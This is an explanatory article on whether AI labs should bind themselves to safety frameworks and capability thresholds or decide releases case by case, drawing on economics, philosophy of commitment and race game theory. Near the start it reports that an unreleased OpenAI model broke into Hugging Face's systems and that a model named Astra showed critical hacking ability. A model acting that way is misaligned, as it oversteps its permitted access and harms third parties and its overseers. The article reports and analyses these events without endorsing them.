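# Standing safety commitments versus case-by-case release decisions by AI labs

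## What is a standing safety commitment?

A standing safety commitment is a rule that a company building advanced AI adopts in advance to govern its later decisions about training and releasing models. For example, a company might commit that if a model can give real help in making a biological weapon, nobody outside the company gets access to it until filters against that use are working. The alternative is to decide case by case, weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each release as it comes up. The companies that face this choice, called frontier developers or labs, train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

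### What a lab decides, and who decides it

A lab makes a series of decisions about a model before launching it publicly, starting with whether to continue training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, called Astra, looked like it might be dangerously good at hacking.

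The next step is internal use, which can begin long before any customer sees the model. A model with access to a company's code and computers can do harm there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal deployment as a separate decision, with a review beforehand. The lab may then give limited access to selected testers or customers, and later open the model to everyone through an online service. The company still runs the model on its own machines and can monitor how people use it. The last step, which many labs never take for their best models, is to publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and try to remove its protections, and the company cannot take the weights back.

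According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company groups these decisions into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. The protections change with each stage. During research, the company relies mostly on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, because it cannot yet trust the model's behaviour.

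OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders, which reviews the protections and can recommend approval, further tests or stronger measures. The company's leadership, which also answers for its revenue, then makes the final decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. The chipmaker Nvidia, which also trains models, scores their risk from one to five. At level four the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at level five an independent committee must.

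### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

Labs set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that acts autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risk with contributions from more than a hundred experts.

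A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during its development. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can, given suitable tools, find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

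Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, monitoring of use, and protection of the weights against theft. Together the two parts make an if-then commitment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the general form from Holden Karnofsky, who helped frame the early proposals: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place. This form is attractive because people who disagree about how soon a model will have capability X can still agree to the commitment.

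In its proposal *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a bioweapon. Its developer would need controls reliable enough that no user could get such help, and security strong enough that nobody could steal the weights and run the model without the controls. If the controls failed, the developer would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If the security failed, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until the security improved.

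Labs cannot always tell whether the "if" condition has been met. Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not establish that the risk is high, and laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Labs have mostly responded by acting as soon as they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, before any final finding, OpenAI tightened security and paused any Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

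"Risk" in such a rule can mean absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, and marginal risk is the risk it adds to what exists without it. Suppose that ten groups a year would use an unfiltered model to work on a weapon. All ten count towards its absolute risk. If nine of them could have had the same help from a rival's model already on sale, only the tenth counts towards its marginal risk. When a rival launches a model, marginal risk can immediately fall sharply while absolute risk stays the same. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies state their acceptable level of risk in marginal terms.

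### One model, two companies

Two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, have each just trained the same model. Tests show that it can coach a biology student through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus, giving far more help than a search engine would. Each lab has a filter meant to catch such requests, but outside testers still get past it too often. The engineers need six more weeks to improve it, and a rival will launch a comparable model next week.

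Alder has a framework under which no model with this ability goes to the public until the filter holds up against outside testers to a stated standard. The release meeting is short because those present only have to settle whether the test results are over the line and whether the filter meets the standard. The results are over the line and the filter doesn't meet the standard, so the model waits. Under the rule, the rival's launch is no reason to go ahead, though someone may well complain about it. The managers can still discuss how to use the six weeks. They might move engineers onto the filter or, if the framework permits it, give a few hospitals early access.

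Birch has no such rule, and its meeting takes all afternoon. The head of sales estimates how many customers Birch would permanently lose to the rival during a six-week delay. The safety team estimates the chance that somebody misuses the model before the filter is ready. Then someone argues that anyone who wants this kind of help could get it from the rival's model in a week anyway, so waiting would lose Birch many customers and protect hardly anyone. This is an argument from marginal risk, and it may be correct. Birch might launch, wait, or launch with the biology features switched off.

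Alder made the main trade-off earlier than Birch, before anyone knew which product would suffer from it. Alder still relies on judgement, since somebody had to choose the threshold and somebody has to interpret the test results. Birch is not necessarily careless, because its managers could hold back a model over a danger that Alder's framework does not mention.

### Two scales

The contrast between standing commitments and case-by-case decisions involves two separate questions, which the labels "firm" and "flexible" conflate. The first is how hard the rule is to change, which depends on who can amend it, how quickly and with what consequences. The second is whether the decision depends on the danger of the lab's own model or on what rivals do.

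Alder and Birch differ on both, which hides the distinction, but changing one thing at a time makes it visible. Suppose Alder's framework had a competitor clause, a provision that lets a lab's safeguards depend on what rival labs do, and only a unanimous board could amend the framework. If the rival launched without a filter, Alder could do the same and still be following its very rigid rule. If Birch had a chief executive who took no interest in competitors, it would wait the six weeks even if that executive had promised nothing to anyone.

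A strict rule can still be easy to change. OpenAI's framework is strict in that it provides for a halt to development when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards. But the company wrote the framework, calls it a living document, and began rewriting it in August 2026 after Astra neared a Critical threshold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The changes that Free Press Journal describes would mostly make the framework more cautious, but a company that can tighten its rules in a few weeks can presumably loosen them as fast. METR wanted developers to guard against rushed or opaque changes to their policies. A lab can slow changes down by requiring a board vote or published reasons, but it still has the power to make them.

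The other scale also has intermediate positions. OpenAI's requirements concern the risk from its own systems, but in 2025 it reserved the right, subject to several conditions, to adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Five broad options recur in the debate, and they fall on the two scales roughly as follows.

| Option | Example | How hard to change | What the decision depends on |
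|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional rule | Never publish the weights of a frontier model | Potentially the hardest, since there is no test result to reinterpret; the lab may still repeal it | Neither test results nor rivals |
| Conditional rule | No release above a threshold until the filter works | As hard as the amendment procedure makes it | The lab's own risk, and rivals too if there is a competitor clause |
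| Disposition | A lab that always waits for its safeguards, with no written rule | Slow to shift while the same people are in charge | Either |
| Public goal | A better filter by January | Easy, at some cost in embarrassment | Usually the lab's own work |
| Full discretion | Birch | There is nothing to change | Whatever the managers choose to weigh |

Pure examples of the first row are rare. OpenAI comes close, because it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, regardless of what each model can do. But the company ties this practice to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it may not be meant to last.

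A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way without reconsidering it in each case. It is the hardest of the five to classify. It can be firmer than any document because a vote can't repeal it. But outsiders can only infer it from what the lab has done so far, and a change of management may end it without any announcement.

Public goals became prominent in February 2026, when Anthropic began to publish a roadmap of targets that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One target was to build an internal system that could break the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal with a target date of 1 January 2027 and "moderate confidence", and records its completion on 6 October 2026. If the team had failed, Anthropic would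 not have had to delay any release. It would have had to disclose the failure publicly, which is a real but much smaller consequence.

### Where the practice came from

The if-then form reached the labs in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic (2023) published the first company framework on 19 September. The company singled out as perhaps its most notable part, in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind, a promise it has since withdrawn. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea, on which it had been consulting with several parties. A good policy, in its outline, covers five things:

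- **Limits:** which observations about dangerous capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe.
- **Protections:** which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how it will catch the warning signs in time.
- **Response:** whether it is prepared to pause if it cannot improve the protections quickly.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders can verify that it keeps its word, and how it may change the policy.

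METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry, because labs would pause only if the tests found danger. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It also suggested an escape clause in case incautious developers rushed ahead, provided that any lab invoking it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

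OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed. Governments then took up the idea, and at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and, from China, Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below those thresholds.

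On the two scales, this is a promise about a lab's own risk, with no exception for rivals, and it is fairly easy to change. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full by the document archive AGORA, lets each company set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and change its approach as long as it publicly explains why.

By the end of 2025, frameworks were common among the leading labs. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one that year, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from the same series, found that more than half of the then-existing frameworks had been announced in 2025. The twelve frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare are from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Ten of these companies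 were among the sixteen original signatories at Seoul, and the comparison omits the other six, which include IBM, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai.

The twelve documents differ in what they require. Meta does not release a model that reaches its High level and stops developing one that reaches its Critical level, while Microsoft requires further review and mitigation at its two upper levels. Few of the documents set an explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk, although such limits are usual in aviation and nuclear power. Bengio and colleagues also found little outside assessment of whether companies comply, partly because most of the frameworks are new and no standard audit exists. Most began as voluntary documents, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to have a framework, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And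 Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes.

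## Why would a lab bind itself in advance?

A lab that adopts a standing commitment gives up options, which seems odd for a careful decision-maker. A lab that decides case by case can do everything a lab with a rule can do, including wait when waiting is the right choice, and it can also go ahead when the rule would have blocked a sensible launch. Economists once saw monetary policy in much the same way. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that discretion seemed to dominate rules until 1977, because a central bank that liked a particular policy could always adopt it without binding itself first.

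The argument that changed this view turns on what other people do before the decision arrives. It holds even for a lab without rivals.

### Plans that stop being best

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose that society would be better off if nobody built there, but that once houses exist, the government does best to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build these, people can predict that it will protect their houses, so they build, and the government then does too. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense of both the houses and their protection.

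Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided case by case would refuse every patent. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. Kydland and Prescott mainly applied the idea to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A government that does what looks best each year keeps trying to exploit this, but people learn to expect the higher inflation, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

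Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, in every period, it is the best choice given what has already happened and given that later policymakers will choose in the same way. With two periods, let S be the value of the whole outcome, π₂ the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people do in the first and second periods. A planner who picks the best π₂ on the day satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0,

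whereas the best overall plan satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The additional term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier behaviour, multiplied by how much that behaviour matters. By the second period x₁ is already fixed, so a planner who decides then leaves the term out. If nobody's early behaviour depends on the later policy, the term is zero and waiting to decide loses nothing.

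The planner in this story is not shortsighted or malicious, and may weigh the entire future correctly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem appears even when all households are identical and so have no conflicting goals.

### A lab and its own engineers

For a lab, the people who act early are its own staff. Suppose the two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, are each a year from finishing another model, and neither has a competitor. Someone has to start work on filters and security well before the launch. Starting early costs 2 (in any unit, say tens of millions of dollars) and cuts the chance that the safeguards are unready on launch day from 50% to 10%. If they are unready, the lab can delay, which costs 12, or release anyway, which causes expected harm of 10.

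The teams have other work to do. They will start early only if they believe that the lab will hold back an unready model, because a delay would spoil their own launch, while harm to strangers would hardly touch their budgets. There are four possible combinations, with these expected costs:

| | Teams start early | Teams don't start early |
|---|---|---|
| Lab delays an unready model | 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.2 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |
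| Lab releases an unready model | 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

In both columns, releasing the model leads to a smaller loss than holding it back, and by launch day the lab can no longer change columns. Birch's managers therefore release, accepting a loss of 10 rather than 12. Everyone who works there can predict this, so nobody starts early, and Birch's expected loss is 5. Alder has a rule against releasing an unready model. Its teams believe the rule will be followed, so they start early, and Alder's expected loss is 3.2. The rule reduces the expected loss by 1.8, even though its only effect on launch day is to raise Alder's loss from 10 to 12 one time in ten.

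Alder's managers would most prefer the bottom-left cell, where they let the teams prepare for a delay that was never going to happen and then launch. That would reduce the loss by another 0.2, but only while the teams were fooled. The top-right cell shows the opposite failure, where a lab keeps a rule its teams never believed in. It loses 6, more than it would have lost with no rule at all.

### When the rule stops paying

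The result depends most on the assumption that the lab can't get early preparation in any other way. If managers could order the work and check that it was good, or if the teams worried about the harm as much as the lab does, Birch would reach a cost of 3 and do better than Alder. Managers can order a team to build a filter by June, but it is harder to make the team work carefully, or to tell before the final tests whether it did. A lab that is good at this, perhaps because it pays bonuses for safeguards that pass early tests, has less need of a rule.

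Whether the rule is worth adopting also depends on the numbers. Let c be the cost of preparation, p the chance of being unready without preparation, q the chance with it, D the cost of delay, and H the harm from releasing while unready. The rule is worth adopting if c + qD < pH, and the lab needs it only if H < D, since otherwise it would delay anyway. Changing one number at a time, the harm has to lie between 6.4 and 12. Below 6.4, the expected cost of preparation and delay exceeds the expected harm avoided. Above 12, even Birch would delay, and its teams, knowing this, would prepare. The delay has to cost between 10 and 30, and preparation has to cost less than 3.8 and bring the chance of being unready below 25%.

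False alarms also reduce the saving. If tests wrongly flag a ready model with probability f, needless delays add 0.9 × 12 × f to Alder's expected losses, and the saving disappears when f reaches one in six.

The lab's incentive also depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose only 6 of the 10 falls on the lab, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the rest falls on strangers. A lab that counts only its own losses expects to lose 3 without the rule and 3.2 with it, so it has no selfish reason to bind itself, even though the strangers would want it to.

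### Ulysses and the robber

The managers discussed so far have wanted the same things throughout, but Homer's Odysseus, or Ulysses, foresaw that his own wishes would change. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing but feared that the song would lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story a standard example of self-binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) also covers a more ordinary version. People give extra weight to rewards that are close, so someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement may still prefer to spend the money each time a chance to save comes up.

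Launch day could affect a lab in a similar way. A year ahead, the managers might put the harm from an unready release at 15, which makes delay the better choice. With customers waiting, they might put it at 10. A rule then protects the earlier judgement, even if no engineer has ever heard of the rule. This helps only if the earlier judgement was the better one. Odysseus knew about the Sirens beforehand and learned nothing useful at the mast, but a lab may learn a great deal about its model in the final weeks before release.

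A lab can also reach an outcome it would never have chosen, even if it has no moment of weakness. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase looks worthwhile, but the high settings are excruciating and he can never permanently go back. A lab that grants small exemptions from its testing standard, one launch at a time, may be in the same position.

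One remedy is for the man to choose a stopping point in advance. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object that he doesn't need a plan, because it is enough to stop somewhere early enough. But even then he has to refuse a step that looks worthwhile by itself.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, saw that losing options can also help a person by changing how others act. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls him the leading discoverer of such paradoxes. In an example that the philosopher Derek Parfit built on Schelling's work, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

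The ropes would have held Odysseus even if the Sirens had known nothing about them, whereas the drug helps only because the robber can see its effect. Alder's rule is like the drug in its effect on the teams, because they would not have prepared for a rule they had never heard of.

### Following through without a rope

Many safety commitments leave the release decision with the lab and rely on it to keep its word. If the model is unready on launch day, delay can no longer change how the teams prepared, and the lab's payoff is still 2 lower if it delays than if it releases. If a rational lab would release at that point, its staff can work this out a year ahead, so the commitment fails to influence their preparation even before the lab breaks it.

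In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) isolates the difficulty with an imagined case. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the money arrives in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. The person is then free to change their mind and keep the money.

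In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person is offered a million dollars to intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make them ill for a day. Most people would happily be ill for a day for that much money. But the money is paid in the morning for the intention alone, so drinking in the afternoon earns nothing. A clear-headed person therefore expects not to drink, and someone who expects not to drink doesn't intend to. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for acting, so people can't form an intention just because they would be rewarded for having it. The same is true of beliefs.

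The main objection to this answer is that it leaves rational people poorer than stubborn ones. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, took that as a sign that Kavka had the wrong idea of rationality. He retold David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops are ready to harvest a week apart. Both gain if they help each other. But the farmer who harvests first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning the help. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone.

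Gauthier's remedy is to assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. It is then rational for a person to keep an assurance as long as they expect to do better by keeping it than if they had never given it. On this view, the farmer should return the help, and the new millionaire should drink the toxin.

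Gauthier called this *constrained maximization* in his earlier work. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it brings the highest benefit anyone can practically attain, so it is rational to acquire the disposition and then to act on it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejected the last step. While the man in the robbery is drugged, he burns his manuscripts and beats his children. The robber already knows that the man is insane, so these acts achieve nothing, but on Gauthier's view they are rational because they come from a useful disposition. Parfit thought it more accurate to say that people sometimes have good reason to make themselves act irrationally. He also argued that benefiting from the belief that an act is rational doesn't make the belief true.

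Gauthier objected that views like Parfit's leave rational people having to get around their own rationality. Parfit accepted this but denied that it counted against him, since people can also benefit from reasoning badly without that making their reasoning good.

The dispute makes little difference to a lab before launch day, because Parfit agreed that people should, if they can, acquire the dispositions that are best for them on balance. On launch day itself, the managers have sufficient reason to wait on Gauthier's view, but on Parfit's view waiting may be a mistake even if they did well to become people who wait.

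The one launch in ten where Alder is unlucky is a hard case even for Gauthier. Alder has already lost 2 on preparation and would lose another 12 by delaying, for a total of 14, while Birch loses at most 10. Alder would have been better off never making the commitment, so by Gauthier's test for a single assurance it should release. If the teams foresee that, they won't prepare.

Gauthier noticed this problem with risky assurances and dealt with it by considering policies instead of single commitments. His examples include a firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices, even when a particular retaliation loses money. The firm can judge this policy by comparing itself with a firm that never had it. Over ten launches with average luck, Alder pays 32 and Birch pays 50, so Alder's policy leaves it better off despite the one expensive delay.

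This solution has a limit. Gauthier held that a rational agent can't sincerely adopt a policy if carrying it out might leave the agent worse off than never having adopted it. If a single delay would bankrupt Alder, its staff have reason to doubt that it will follow the rule.

Edward McClennen defended a similar idea under the name *resolute choice*. A resolute chooser makes a plan and carries it out even when another act would now serve them better, provided that the plan fits a beneficial general policy. McClennen saw this as coordination between a person's earlier and later selves. Tonight's self wants the million and tomorrow's self would rather skip the toxin, but the person is better off if the later self carries out the plan.

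In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman raised an objection that J. J. C. Smart had earlier made to moral rules. If someone accepts a rule only because it has good results, and can see that breaking it this time would have better results, then keeping it looks like superstition.

Bratman still thought that plans should be fairly stable, because reopening a question takes time and other people arrange their own affairs around one's plans. It is therefore reasonable to make a habit of not reconsidering, even when new information might have changed the answer. But if changing course would obviously be better, he thought that a person should reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement. McClennen argued that this view allows reconsideration too readily, because the benefits of coordination that Bratman accepts would also justify resoluteness in the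 toxin case.

Alder faces the same difficulty. The advantage of releasing an unready model was obvious from the start, so Bratman's habits would fail in the very cases the rule is meant for. His exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgment may save part of the argument, since managers with a year's revenue at stake have such a reason when release seems obviously right to them.

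### From a person to a company

Bratman thought that Smart's problem would not trouble someone designing an artificial planning system. The designer can build in whatever policy of sticking to plans works best overall, because the designer isn't the one who later has to pass up a better result. A company can divide the work similarly. The board writes the rule with all future launches in mind, and a release manager checks the test results against it, with no authority to make exceptions. Nobody then has to consider both the rule's overall benefits and the gain from breaking it in a particular case, unless the board takes back the decision, which it usually can.

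A company's commitment also doesn't have to be an intention in anyone's mind. The billionaire's scanner checks for an intention, but Alder's engineers only need to predict what the people in charge will do. They can base that prediction on the written rule, the procedure for amending it, and what happened the last time a model wasn't ready.

Other parts of the argument apply poorly to companies. A person who gives an assurance normally expects to keep it personally, but a company's staff, directors and owners change, and its rules pass to people who never agreed to them. Kydland and Prescott argued that time inconsistency arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do now. Memory and pride may partly do this for an individual, but a new chief executive does not remember making the promise and may take some pride in dropping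 it.

An executive who is about to leave is like the farmer bound for Florida. They get the credit for this launch, and their successors have to work with teams that no longer believe management. Gauthier's test is also harder to apply, because it is unclear who should be better off than if the company had never adopted the policy. Shareholders who bought in last month may bear the full cost of a delay without having gained from earlier smooth launches.

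Turnover can also help a commitment last. A company can keep hiring people who care about a rule, so support for it can outlast any one employee's career. Any who joined because of the rule may leave if management abandons it.

### Making a broken promise expensive

A commitment device penalises breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. Kavka's billionaire forbids several such devices, including making the promise to someone who would never release the person from it, and arranging that, if they back out, they will lose everything to their least favourite political party or be killed by a hired killer. Labs are free to use commitment devices, though theirs are milder.

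| Device | What it makes costly | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Staff, customers and officials put less trust in the lab's next promise | Nobody notices the breach, or the people deciding will soon be gone |
| Published rule | The lab has to explain an open contradiction | The wording is vague enough to deny a breach, or the lab amends the rule first |
| Contract | The lab owes damages or loses the deal | The other party agrees to waive the term |
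| Board vote | Managers need time, and have to persuade directors who go on record | The directors want the launch as well |

In the worked example, a small penalty is enough to bind the lab. Releasing an unready model has an advantage of only 2 over delaying, so any penalty above 2 makes delaying the better choice. The teams can see this, so they prepare, and the lab reaches a cost of 3.2 without ever incurring the penalty.

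Reputation alone might be enough to make the lab keep its word. Suppose that after one breach the teams never believe in the rule again. The lab gains 2 from the breach and loses 1.8 on every later launch, so it does better to keep its word if the chance of another launch after each one is above about 53%. But this fails if everybody knows which launch will be the last. The lab has no reason to keep its word on that launch, so the teams don't prepare for it. The lab then has nothing to lose by breaking its word on the launch before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier launch, back to the first.

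A limited penalty won't stop a lab from breaking its rule when releasing now gains the lab more than the penalty takes away. If the penalty is 5 and the loss from delay rises from 12 to 25, releasing now saves the lab 15, so it will break the rule and accept the penalty. Stronger penalties would hold the lab to the rule in more cases, including those in which almost everyone would agree that it should release.

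Kydland and Prescott preferred rules that are simple and easy to understand, so that a breach is obvious. They also suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies. In their example, Congress would set rules for taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. A lab could similarly apply any loosening of its framework only to models it has not yet begun to train, so managers about to launch a model would gain nothing by loosening it.

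## How do rivals change what a commitment achieves?

A binding rule can change how a lab's own staff prepare, but competitors also respond to it. If a lab promises restraint, a rival may hold back as well, or it may launch and take the lab's customers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps predict which response is more likely.

### Two labs, one launch

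Suppose Alder and Birch now compete, and each has a model whose safeguards aren't ready. Each must decide whether to hold or release its model without knowing what the other will do. The table gives two versions of their payoffs, in arbitrary units that combine profit and safety.

| What the labs do | Version 1: a lone releaser escapes the danger | Version 2: a lone releaser shares the danger |
|---|---|---|
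| Both hold | 6 each | 6 each |
| One releases alone | 8 for the releaser, 0 for the other | 5 for the releaser, 0 for the other |
| Both release | 2 each | 2 each |

Version 1 is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer that neither defects than that both do. If Birch holds, Alder gets 8 by releasing and 6 by holding. If Birch releases, Alder gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding. Birch faces the same choice, so both release and get 2 each, although they would each get 6 if both held.

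If Alder promises to hold whatever happens and everyone believes it, Birch gets 6 by holding and 8 by releasing, so it releases. Alder then gets 0, less than it would have had with no promise. The public may still gain, since one unready model is on the market instead of two, but Alder alone bears the loss.

It works better for Alder to promise to hold only if Birch does, provided that Alder can see Birch's choice first. Birch then gets 6 if it holds and 2 if it doesn't, so it holds. But once Birch has held, Alder could get 8 instead of 6 by breaking its word, so Birch will believe the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2.

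In version 2, a lab that releases alone loses 3 from the danger it creates, perhaps through lawsuits or restrictions on the whole industry. It therefore gets 5, less than the 6 it would get if both labs held. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold as long as it is confident that the other will too. Both labs may still release if they distrust each other, because holding alone is the worst outcome for either. But a credible promise from Alder to hold is now enough to make Birch hold, without any threat or contract, because Birch gets 6 by holding and only 5 by releasing.

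How confident does a lab need to be? Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give a general condition. Let a be a lab's payoff when both hold, b when it holds alone, c when it releases alone and d when both release, and let p be the probability it assigns to the other lab holding. It should hold if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

No value of p satisfies this in version 1. In version 2, p has to exceed two thirds.

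The condition implies that five things make cooperation more likely: more trust (p), a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss from holding alone, a smaller gain from releasing alone, and a worse result when everyone releases. In version 2, changing any one of the four payoffs by one unit in the helpful direction lowers the confidence a lab needs from 67% to 50%.

Askell and colleagues think that liability, regulation and careful customers shift the payoffs in this way in older industries, which is probably why drug companies don't compete by cutting back on safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

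### Repeated launches and hidden breaches

Labs launch models again and again, so a lab that exploits a rival today may pay for it later. Take the payoffs of version 1 and suppose that each lab holds until it discovers that the other has released, and from then on always releases. Let δ be the weight a lab gives to the next period relative to the current one, and k the number of periods a breach goes unseen. A lab that keeps holding gets 6 in every period. A lab that breaches gets 8 for k periods and 2 in every period after that. Holding is at least as good if

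δ^k ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 2) = 1/3.

The numerator is the gain from cheating in each period before discovery, and the denominator is the drop in payoff upon discovery. If the other lab notices after one period, δ must be at least 0.33, which requires very little patience. The minimum rises to about 0.69 if the other lab takes three periods to notice, and to about 0.91 if it takes twelve.

This makes verification important, especially for some promises. Everyone can see a public launch on the day it happens, but a training run or an internal deployment can continue for months without competitors knowing. A mutual promise to stop training therefore needs either very patient labs or some way to inspect what they are doing.

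Askell and colleagues note that repeating a prisoner's dilemma may make its payoffs more like those of a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. With δ at 0.9 and discovery after one period, two labs that hold conditionally average 6 per period. A lab that always releases averages 2.6 against one that holds conditionally, which averages 1.8. Two labs that always release get 2. A lab therefore does better by holding conditionally if it is at least 6% confident that the other will do the same, or at least 19% confident if discovery takes three periods.

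This result has two weak points. First, a lab may mistake permitted work for a breach, and a rule of permanent retaliation would then end cooperation over an error, so Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness. Second, as with reputation, future punishment hardly matters to a lab that expects the next launch to be the last important one. Very rapid progress could therefore make the labs' situation more like a game played once.

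### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race of that kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

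A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, where e is the level of enmity. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

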